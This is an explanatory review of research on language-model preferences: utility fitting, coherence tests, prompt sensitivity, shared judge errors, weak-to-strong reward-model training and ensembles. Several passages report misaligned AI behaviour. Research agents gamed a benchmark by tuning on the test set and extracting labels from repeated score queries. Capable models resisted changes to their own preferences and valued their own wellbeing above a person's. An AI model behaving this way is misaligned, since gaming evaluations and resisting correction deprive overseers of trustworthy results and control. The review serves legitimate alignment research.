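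A model's preferences are steady if its choices rarely contradict one another, and two models' preferences are alike if the models make the same choices. Preferences can be both steady and alike but still far from what people want. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, and two such judges always agree, even when the longer answer is worse.

### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

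The best-known evidence for steadier preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 chat models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They usually asked each question ten times, and then again with the options swapped. They took the share of replies that favoured an outcome as the model's probability of preferring it.

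The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used a program to select the most informative ones. It favoured pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated values and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

Next they fitted a Thurstonian model, an older relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the value, or utility, of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers A to B is then

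P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If A has a mean of 1.0, B has a mean of 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.8), or 79%. Bradley–Terry would use the sigmoid function instead and would not give each outcome its own variance.

The researchers then tested how orderly the choices were by counting cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of winners are circular. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable and was below 1% in the largest. The fitted utilities of more capable models also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately, and larger models chose more decisively. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad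 multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the trends concern what models can do as well as their size.

Swapping the order of the options matters for this result. When they had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt forbids a tie. Counting such pairs as 50–50 made the utilities fit much better. But a developer who shows an LLM judge each pair in only one order would record these replies as real preferences.

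### Does an improved option win more often?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices doesn't show that the choices rest on coherent values. They argue that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

To test this, they took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and turned each one into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. Each ladder varies a single property. An example in the writing instructions is a generator that ranges from poor to excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised 35 of them. GPT-5.5 checked whether the order of the versions was clear, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

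Each model then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each with seven win rates. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fail because of the drop from 50% to 48%. The table shows the share of curves that passed for the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, which means working through the question before answering.

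| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best in both columns, and the smallest model beat the largest when only the smallest used reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't grow with capability and that reasoning matters more than size. They suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs, called distillation, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

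The conclusion about reasoning depends heavily on the GPT-5.4 family, where reasoning added 17 to 33 points. Opus and Nemotron gained only 2 to 4 points, and GLM-4.5 dropped by almost 9. Size also had a large effect in one comparison, with Mini beating Nano by 29 points without reasoning.

When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two rungs directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time, so the failures don't come from an inability to tell the rungs apart. The dips appeared only when it compared each rung with something else.

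The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence, though, because a flat curve passes. If a model always prefers curing a disease to any version of the generator, every win rate is zero and the curve never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend across the rungs, the lowest share of all the models. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without such a trend. By contrast, GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning had a reliable trend in 86% of its curves, but at least 61% of its curves had such a trend and still failed because of a dip somewhere. Models with firm, all-or-nothing choices therefore pass more easily than models whose choices shift gradually.

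The same problem probably explains part of the lowest result, 10.1% for a pretrained-only version of GLM-4.5. The researchers read this model's preferences from its word probabilities rather than by counting replies. Probabilities almost never tie, so a curve can fail because of a dip of a tenth of a percentage point. When the researchers measured how closely each curve followed a smooth order, this model was among the best of the 16 configurations.

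### How both results can hold

A curve can fail the ladder test without creating a cycle. Suppose a model picks the fourth rung over some statement 90% of the time and the fifth rung over the same statement 85% of the time. The curve fails, but the model still prefers both rungs to the statement and the fifth rung to the fourth, so the *Utility Engineering* test detects no contradiction. A cycle would arise only if the model usually picked the fourth rung over the statement and the statement over the fifth rung.

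The ladder test is also stricter, because each curve has six steps and a single error fails it. If each step had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, only 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average of 59.5% across all 16 configurations. The rungs of a ladder are also close together, whereas a list that contains both a kayak and a global catastrophe has many pairs on which even an erratic model will seldom reverse its choice.

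The studies also tested different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, while Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly recent and much more capable ones. Steadiness could rise quickly with size among weak models, then depend more on how a model was trained than on its size. On the ladders, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

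For an LLM judge, the ladder result matters most when the answers are similar in quality, as they often are when they all come from the same policy. A larger judge may always rank an excellent answer above a terrible one but still be inconsistent about which of two good answers is better.

### How much depends on the wording?

Preferences that hold for only one wording of a prompt are a poor guide to a judge's verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed with the way questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, renamed the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But they tested only two models, both from one developer, so we can't tell from these results whether this robustness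 grows with scale.

Other changes of format had much larger effects. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 survey questions to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often shifted the models' replies by more than the typical difference between people of different countries.

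A second experiment was closer to what an LLM judge does. The models compared pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons before rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six values tested. So did telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

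Khan and colleagues also re-examined the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it ranked the countries unequally, as in the original study. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

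The neutral answers make the size of the leaning doubtful, though they don't prove that it is absent, since training may have taught the model to treat all lives as equal when it can say so. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but a large exchange rate like this can come from a weak preference. They fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, then looked for numbers with equal utility. If saving ten times as many lives raises the utility by only 0.23, a leaning of 0.23 towards one country is enough for a ten-to-one rate. With a combined spread of 1 in the Thurstonian formula, a model with that leaning would favour the country in only 59% of forced choices between equal numbers of lives.

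Developers make the same choice of format when they use an LLM as a judge. If the prompt allows ties, the judge may return a tie for a pair on which it would otherwise give a clear verdict. When comparing an old judge with a new one, developers need to use the same format for both.

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no right answer. Five models compared pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities. For each pair, the researchers used 50 paraphrases of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and presented the options in both orders. The wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in the choices, depending on the model and the type of item, and most of the rest was unexplained noise.

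In the study's only comparison between successive versions of a model, Gemini 3 Flash was less sensitive to wording than Gemini 2.5 Flash on numbers (wording accounted for 4% of the variation, compared with 10%) and cities (1% compared with 3%), but about equally sensitive on names. This is modest evidence that newer models are steadier.

Blumer and colleagues also measured how inconsistent the choices were under each wording, by finding the ranking that conflicts with the fewest choices and counting the conflicts that remained. When the model chose between numbers, the conflicts ranged from 0.2% of choices to a third, depending on the wording. Choices were most consistent under "which one would you put first?", which the model seems to have treated as a request to sort the numbers. They were least consistent when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy". A developer who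 picked a judge's prompt for its consistency alone might therefore choose one that measures the wrong thing.

The role a prompt gives the model can affect its preferences even more. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities over 6,000 tasks for a default assistant and six personas, including a slacker and an evil character. No two sets had a correlation above 0.51. These roles are extreme, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that even an ordinary deployment can affect a model's preferences between countries.

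Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does. In Mazeika and colleagues' test, the largest models chose their highest-utility option on a little over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and that share rose with scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeated the fitting procedure on newer models, reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. Judging answers is also a separate task, so a model's preferences about other things, such as kayaks and asteroids, are only indirect evidence of how it would judge.

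### Do different models come to prefer the same things?

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by calculating the cosine similarity between every two models' lists of 500 utilities. This is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. More capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. The differences between each model's utilities and those of the four models closest to it in MMLU score also shrank with capability. The researchers suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data.

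Some of this convergence could occur because each model's preferences become steadier. Suppose two weak models have the same underlying preferences, but half the variation in each one's fitted utilities is independent noise. The correlation between their utilities would be 0.5. For two stronger models with those same preferences but only 5% noise, it would be 0.95. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to fit each model's utilities twice, using separate replies, and measure how well the two fits correlate.

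Including extreme outcomes also raises the measured similarity between models' preferences. Any two competent models will rate a devastating asteroid strike below a fall in poverty, and a few such extremes can produce a high correlation between models that disagree about everything in between. LLM judges seldom have to choose between options that differ so much.

Models share some preferences that have no obvious justification. All five models in Blumer and colleagues' study favoured larger numbers, choosing them in 70% to 79% of comparisons, and favoured names that were popular for babies born in 2020. But Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for the other models.

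Specific differences can also persist as models become more similar overall. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between Llama and Gemma on "Freedom" and "Love" was no smaller in the larger models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, found that models' behaviour diverged when they acted as agents with few constraints.

### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

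Questions with right answers allow a cleaner test of whether models become more alike, because researchers can remove the agreement that comes from accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for this called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but calculates observed and chance agreement from the models' probabilities.

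Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For questions with k options, chance agreement is

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The second term covers the case in which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. If both models average 60% on questions with ten options, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. An observed agreement of 0.50 then gives a CAPA of 0.20.

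The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band. They left out pairs from the same developer, which might be alike because one was trained from the other. CAPA rose with capability on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and BIG-Bench Hard. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they share more of them than their accuracy would predict.

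The cause is uncertain. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among pretrained-only models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Benchmark errors could also contribute, because strong models that correctly reject a wrong answer key would all appear to make the same mistake.

Rising confidence might contribute too. A model that gives 60% probability to the right answer on every question and spreads the rest evenly would have a CAPA of 0 with an exact copy of itself, because the measure treats its uncertainty as independent guessing. A pair of models could therefore score higher just by becoming more certain. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with alternative measures, so rising confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

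In a second experiment, nine LLM judges decided whether answers by 39 models were correct, without seeing the reference answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this correlation, since capable models resemble capable judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it.

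Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. A judge model that has learned a falsehood will accept an answer based on it, whichever model wrote the answer. This bias also appeared between unrelated models, so it goes beyond the slight preference of reward models for text by their own base model.

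Larger judges usually showed less of this bias. The correlation fell from 0.60 for the smallest Qwen judge to 0.42 for the largest, and from 0.65 for the smaller Llama 3.1 judge to 0.45 for the larger. It was 0.65 for both Gemma judges. When a developer switches to a larger judge, the ranking of policies may therefore change partly because the new judge catches errors that the old one shared. But if both judges make the same error, their agreement will hide it, and adding similar judges to a panel won't reveal it.

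### Are the shared preferences closer to people's?

None of these trends measures how closely models' preferences match people's. Mazeika and colleagues interpret convergence as a reason for concern, because capable models have some preferences that few people would endorse. For example, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more averse to gaining power by force, but more averse to future changes in their own preferences as well.

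Khan and colleagues compared models directly with people, though not across model sizes. They asked the five models to answer survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as answers from people in different countries differed from one another. A prompt optimised on real survey answers reduced this to about twice as much.

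Training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen standard more directly than scale does. Mazeika and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate how members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from American census data, would vote on pairs of outcomes. Llama 3.1 8B initially agreed with the simulated majority on 73.2% of test pairs, and on 90.6% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the assembly's other decisions.

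## Does a strong model trained by a weaker one learn the intended standard?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than its teacher, but it copies many of the teacher's mistakes. In the first large experiment on preference data, the strong model's gain in accuracy over its teacher was only about a tenth of what correct labels would have produced.

A developer could try to keep the same standard across reward models by using an old one to train its successor. The old model would label a large set of comparisons, and the developer would train a stronger base model on those labels. The citizens' assembly experiment did the reverse, using a larger model to label data for a smaller one. Researchers call what the stronger model learns from a weaker one weak-to-strong generalization. Many study it as a stand-in for a future in which people would have to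 supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### Three models and a ratio

The design that later work follows comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained three models for each test:

- The teacher is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples.
- The student is a larger model trained only on the teacher's labels.
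- The ceiling is the same larger model trained on correct labels.

For preference data, "correct" just means the choices that people made. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right on 65% of pairs, the ceiling on 75% and the student on 66%, the PGR is (66 − 65) / (75 − 65), or 10%. The PGR is 0% when the student matches its teacher and 100% when it matches the ceiling.

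Like the accuracies it is built from, PGR doesn't show how often the student and the teacher give the same verdict.

### Preference data was the hardest case

Burns and colleagues used pretrained-only models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 standard language tasks, a set of chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

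| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps in size | PGR fell |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

The reward models did poorly even when the teacher and student were close in size. Training a chain of models, each a bit larger than the last and each labelling data for the next, improved results on chess but not on reward modeling.

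Burns and colleagues left open why preference data was so much harder, but one of their experiments suggests a possible reason. Before training the student to judge, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the preference data, including the replies people had ranked worst but not the rankings. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. The pretrained models may therefore have lacked a prominent representation of what makes a good reply, and training on many replies may have given them one. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have given the student information that a weak teacher couldn't.

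Training for too long also hurt. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the human labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point added about 5 points of PGR, and combining this with the extra text training brought PGR to 30–40%. A developer couldn't stop at the best point in practice, because finding it requires the correct labels.

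### Which mistakes does the student copy?

The fall in accuracy suggests that the student first learns something like the intended standard and later learns the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues checked this by measuring how often the two models gave the same verdict. Agreement was high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the teacher's errors.

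Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 pairs, and the student agrees with it on 66 of those 70 and on 24 of the 30 it gets wrong. The two models agree on 90 pairs, and the student is right on 66 + 6 = 72. If the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 20%. Both models are wrong on 24 of the 90 pairs they agree on, though the 90% agreement might please a developer who wanted to preserve the old standard.

Burns and colleagues trained student models to fit a weaker teacher's labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for future models taught by people. A larger model has had little reason to learn what mistakes a small language model makes, whereas pretraining data contains many human mistakes, so imitating a human teacher, errors included, may be much easier for a future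 student.

In the example, the student changed ten verdicts to gain two points of accuracy. For verdicts on pairs, the gain can never exceed the disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result for numerical scores that runs the other way. Under certain conditions, the gain is at least as large as the disagreement:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

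Both errors are average squared differences from the true scores, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's.

For instance, suppose two answers say the same thing in different words and both deserve a 5. The teacher gives the longer one a 7 and the shorter one a 5. The student's features are the same for both answers, so it has to give them the same score, and the closest it can get to the teacher's scores is 6 and 6. The teacher's mean squared error is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 and the student's is 1. The student's error is lower by exactly the misfit, the mean squared difference between its scores and the teacher's, which is also 1.

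In the proof, each possible set of scores is a point in space. The scorings available to the student form a convex set, so any blend of two available scorings is also available. Training picks the point in this set closest to the teacher. If the true scoring is also in the set, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the truth would also bring it closer to the teacher, so it wouldn't have been the closest point. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

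The convexity condition holds if training changes only the score layer and leaves the features fixed. The condition that the true scoring is available is more worrying. Suppose the longer answer was better and the true scores were 7 and 5. The student still gives 6 and 6 and the misfit is still 1, but now the teacher has no error and the student has an error of 1, so the same disagreement now reflects a loss of accuracy.

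The theorem also doesn't help with mistakes that the student can represent. If the teacher had overrated both answers and given each a 6, the student would have reproduced the scores exactly, so both the misfit and the gain would have been zero. A student can therefore discard a teacher's bias towards length or flattery only to the extent that its available scorings can't fit that bias, and a strong base model represents both length and flattery well.

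Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit on artificial data and in predicting molecular properties such as solubility. When they swapped the models' roles, so that the one with better features taught the one with worse features, the misfit instead matched how much worse the student did than its teacher. The same thing happened when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the larger network then learned the worse features. Disagreement between a new reward model and its teacher therefore doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse, unless there is some other reason to trust the new model's features.

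Reward models don't train on squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing between categories. When the set of scorings available to the student isn't convex, they instead study mixtures of several strong models, and their guarantee includes an extra error term that shrinks as more models are added.

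Without such conditions, the guarantee is much weaker. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive an upper limit on the student's error:

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √misfit)².

This limit rises with disagreement. When the teacher was right, the limit is (0 + 1)² = 1, which equals the student's error.

Osooli and colleagues also looked for cases where the student confidently prefers the wrong answer while the teacher is nearly undecided. Comparing the student with the teacher would probably miss these mistakes. The researchers trained teachers and students in four ways on two preference datasets and read each model's preference from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The mistakes were most strongly associated with high variance in the student's scores. The researchers call them "blind-spot deception", but their measure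 involves only confidence and error, not intent to deceive.

### Recovering more of the gap

Later methods have greatly raised the PGR on preference data, at least with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter chat model to train a 4-billion-parameter pretrained model. The data came from the human preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included items from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

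One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 78% by using the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels. It first collects the untrained strong model's preference on each pair, using several prompts and both orders of the answers. It then estimates how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model's preference matches the label. Where the label looks unreliable, the corrected label depends mostly on the strong model's preference. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then repeats the estimate using the student's predictions.

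There are two reasons to be cautious about the 97%. First, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. Some kept the random seeds that happened to score best, and some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Second, when Wen and colleagues tried the label-correction method on a helpfulness dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it added only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's own preferences on those comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for these preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice between "A" and "B".

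Even where it works, this approach keeps less of the teacher's standard. If the teacher has misjudged a fact, the strong model's judgment is probably more reliable. But if the choice between two responses depends on taste or values, a correction would tend to replace the teacher's standard with the base model's leanings, which can vary by model, as Llama's and Gemma's do on freedom and love. PGR would reflect this replacement only if it changed how often the student matched the test labels.

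### Does the standard carry over to other data?

A student may also learn patterns in the dataset that happen to predict the labels. Le and colleagues tested for this by training on one preference dataset and testing on others that are supposed to measure the same quality. They used three datasets for helpfulness (Anthropic's human comparisons, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three for harmlessness (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The datasets differ in many ways at once. For example, GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, while several human annotators labeled each item in HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3's prompts are also more than three times as long as those in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

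For each dataset, the researchers trained a teacher on half of the training data with the original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half for the student. They did this with two pairs of models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama teaching an 8-billion-parameter one and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teaching an 8-billion-parameter one, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Here is what happened when the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

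| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1B) | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student (8B), ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 8B model with HelpSteer3's original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| 8B model trained on the tested dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

Le and colleagues summarise such results with three measures. The source gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on, here 1.7 points. The transfer gain is the same difference on another dataset, here 1.5 points on Anthropic's data and 4.8 on UltraFeedback. The net transfer score subtracts any loss on the source dataset from the transfer gain. For example, a Qwen student trained on UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 but trailed it by 0.4 points on UltraFeedback, so its net transfer score was 3.2.

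These measures are differences in accuracy, which makes them much more stable than PGR. In one test, a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had a PGR of 1,537.5%. Its teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so the PGR came from dividing the student's gain of 1.23 points by the 0.08-point gap between teacher and ceiling. That gap amounts to a single pair in a test set of 1,222. The ceiling's accuracy also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If it had been that much lower, the gap would have been negative and the same student would have had a PGR of about −360%. Despite its high PGR, the student did 0.4 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

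Le and colleagues conclude that success on the source dataset can hide failure on others. That is true of individual cases, but overall the students did learn something that carries over to unfamiliar datasets. With ordinary training, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfer tests, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other. Its average gain over the teacher was about 2.4 points on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.2 on familiar ones.

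The strong models trained on a weak teacher's labels fell short of a model trained on the tested dataset's own labels, though, by 6.4 points on average. A strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels was already 5.2 points short, and replacing those labels with a weak teacher's added about 1.2 points to the gap. The choice of dataset therefore affected the learned standard considerably more than the quality of the teacher did. This fits the earlier argument that comparisons leave much of the standard undetermined, but the datasets may also reflect different ideas of helpfulness.

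### Do weak labels distort what the student already knows?

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels moves a strong model's internal representations towards features peculiar to the source dataset, at the expense of broadly useful ones from pretraining. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring, penalises this movement. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and compare its hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, with the student's:

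loss = preference loss + λ × (movement on answer A + movement on answer B).

The movement is the average squared difference between the last-layer hidden states of the student and the frozen copy, computed only over the answer's tokens. A larger λ keeps the student closer to its starting point. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time, and the researchers discard it afterwards.

For the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic's data and from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback, while accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 77.6%. Across all the datasets, Le and colleagues found that anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with ordinary training and two other methods. The 60 comparisons are not all independent, because the net transfer score equals the transfer gain whenever the student at least matches its teacher on the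 source dataset, as every anchored student did. When the HelpSteer3-trained reward models chose among four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, the anchored model also picked the best answer more often than the ordinary one, 48.9% of the time compared with 45.2%.

Anchored students transferred worse than ordinarily trained ones in at least five of the 24 tests. The clearest failure was a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, which scored 56.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, while the ordinary student and the teacher both scored 59.4%. But the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse than the teacher on that data, at 58.4%, so weak labels can't be the main cause.

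Another method in the comparison, SEAM, did far better on that test. The untrained strong model writes reasons based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. The resulting student scored 67.6% on Anthropic's data but only 64.2% on HelpSteer3, more than 11 points below its teacher. The pretrained Qwen model apparently already had much of the information it needed to predict Anthropic's labels, but training towards HelpSteer3's standard did not lead it to use that information.

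The best evidence for the distortion hypothesis is that anchoring cut the part of the shortfall that came from weak labels from about 1.2 points to 0.2. Le and colleagues also froze the trained models and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to their hidden states using HelpSteer3's original labels. The probe was right on 75.2% of HelpSteer3 pairs with the anchored model and 71.1% with the ordinary one, and it was also more accurate with the anchored model on both unfamiliar datasets. So anchored models hold more usable information about people's preferences.

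Neither result shows that weak labels in particular cause the harm. The 0.2-point figure compares an anchored student with an unanchored model trained on the original labels, and anchoring might have improved that model too. The researchers probed only weakly supervised students, so they have no baseline from the pretrained model to show that anything was lost. They got the best results with the smallest of the three values of λ they tried, which anchored the student least strongly to the pretrained model, and a still smaller value might have done better. Penalizing changes to the network's weights instead of its hidden states also helped transfer, and on UltraFeedback it helped more than anchoring did.

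Burns and colleagues' own probes suggest the opposite. On a subset of their language tasks, a probe fitted with correct labels was right 72% of the time on the pretrained model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the intended concept easier to read from the network, even though the model's answers still contained mistakes copied from those labels. Each probe used the same task the model had trained on, so the results don't rule out damage to features that matter for other tasks.

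Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study that possibility mathematically. In their setup, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the network's representation. Pretraining gives the strong model rough information about where each direction lies. They prove that the strong model can learn the direction for its weak teacher's task while keeping its features for other tasks nearly intact, whereas standard training on correct scores can overwrite features that resemble the one being learned.

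In this proof, the training method, not the weak labels, protects the student's other features. The student generates its own training examples, almost all of them about the teacher's task, and the training rule transforms the teacher's scores before using them. Awano and Suzuki's version of standard training has neither safeguard. Le and colleagues trained their students on a fixed dataset, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but the proof does show that a weak teacher need not damage a student's other knowledge.

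These results support the claim that training on a single preference dataset can pull a strong model away from features that would have helped elsewhere, and that limiting how far it moves often helps. This claim is narrower than the one Le and colleagues started from. To find out whether weak labels make this problem worse, researchers could anchor a second student that learns from the original labels and see whether it improves by as much.

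## Can several reward models check one another?

Comparing several reward models can reveal errors that only some of them make, but not an error that they all make. Reward models built on the same base model share many errors, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a judgment is right.

Researchers call a group of reward models used together an ensemble. Ensembles are attractive because developers can check whether the models agree on a verdict even without correct labels to tell them whether it is right. Developers can combine the models' scores or treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

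### Building and combining an ensemble

The ensembles that need the least compute have members that share one language model. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, describes ensembles that train several score layers on top of the shared model or several LoRA adapters within it. Dropout uses a single model and switches off random parts of its internal state each time it scores an answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned five complete copies of one pretrained model, changing only the score layer's starting values and the order of the data. Pretraining a separate base model for each member takes the most compute.

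Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose five members score answer A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score answer B at 2.5.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 | B |

If the 7 is an error, using the mean lets one faulty member determine the result. If it instead reflects a real strength of A that only that member detected, the other two rules discard that information.

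The scores must also be comparable. If an arbitrary constant lowers all of one member's scores by 10 points, the minimum is always that member's score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added to the training loss a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Why correlated errors limit the gain

Treat each member's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose there are K members, each error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors then consists of K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

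(K × s² + K(K − 1) × ρs²) / K² = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

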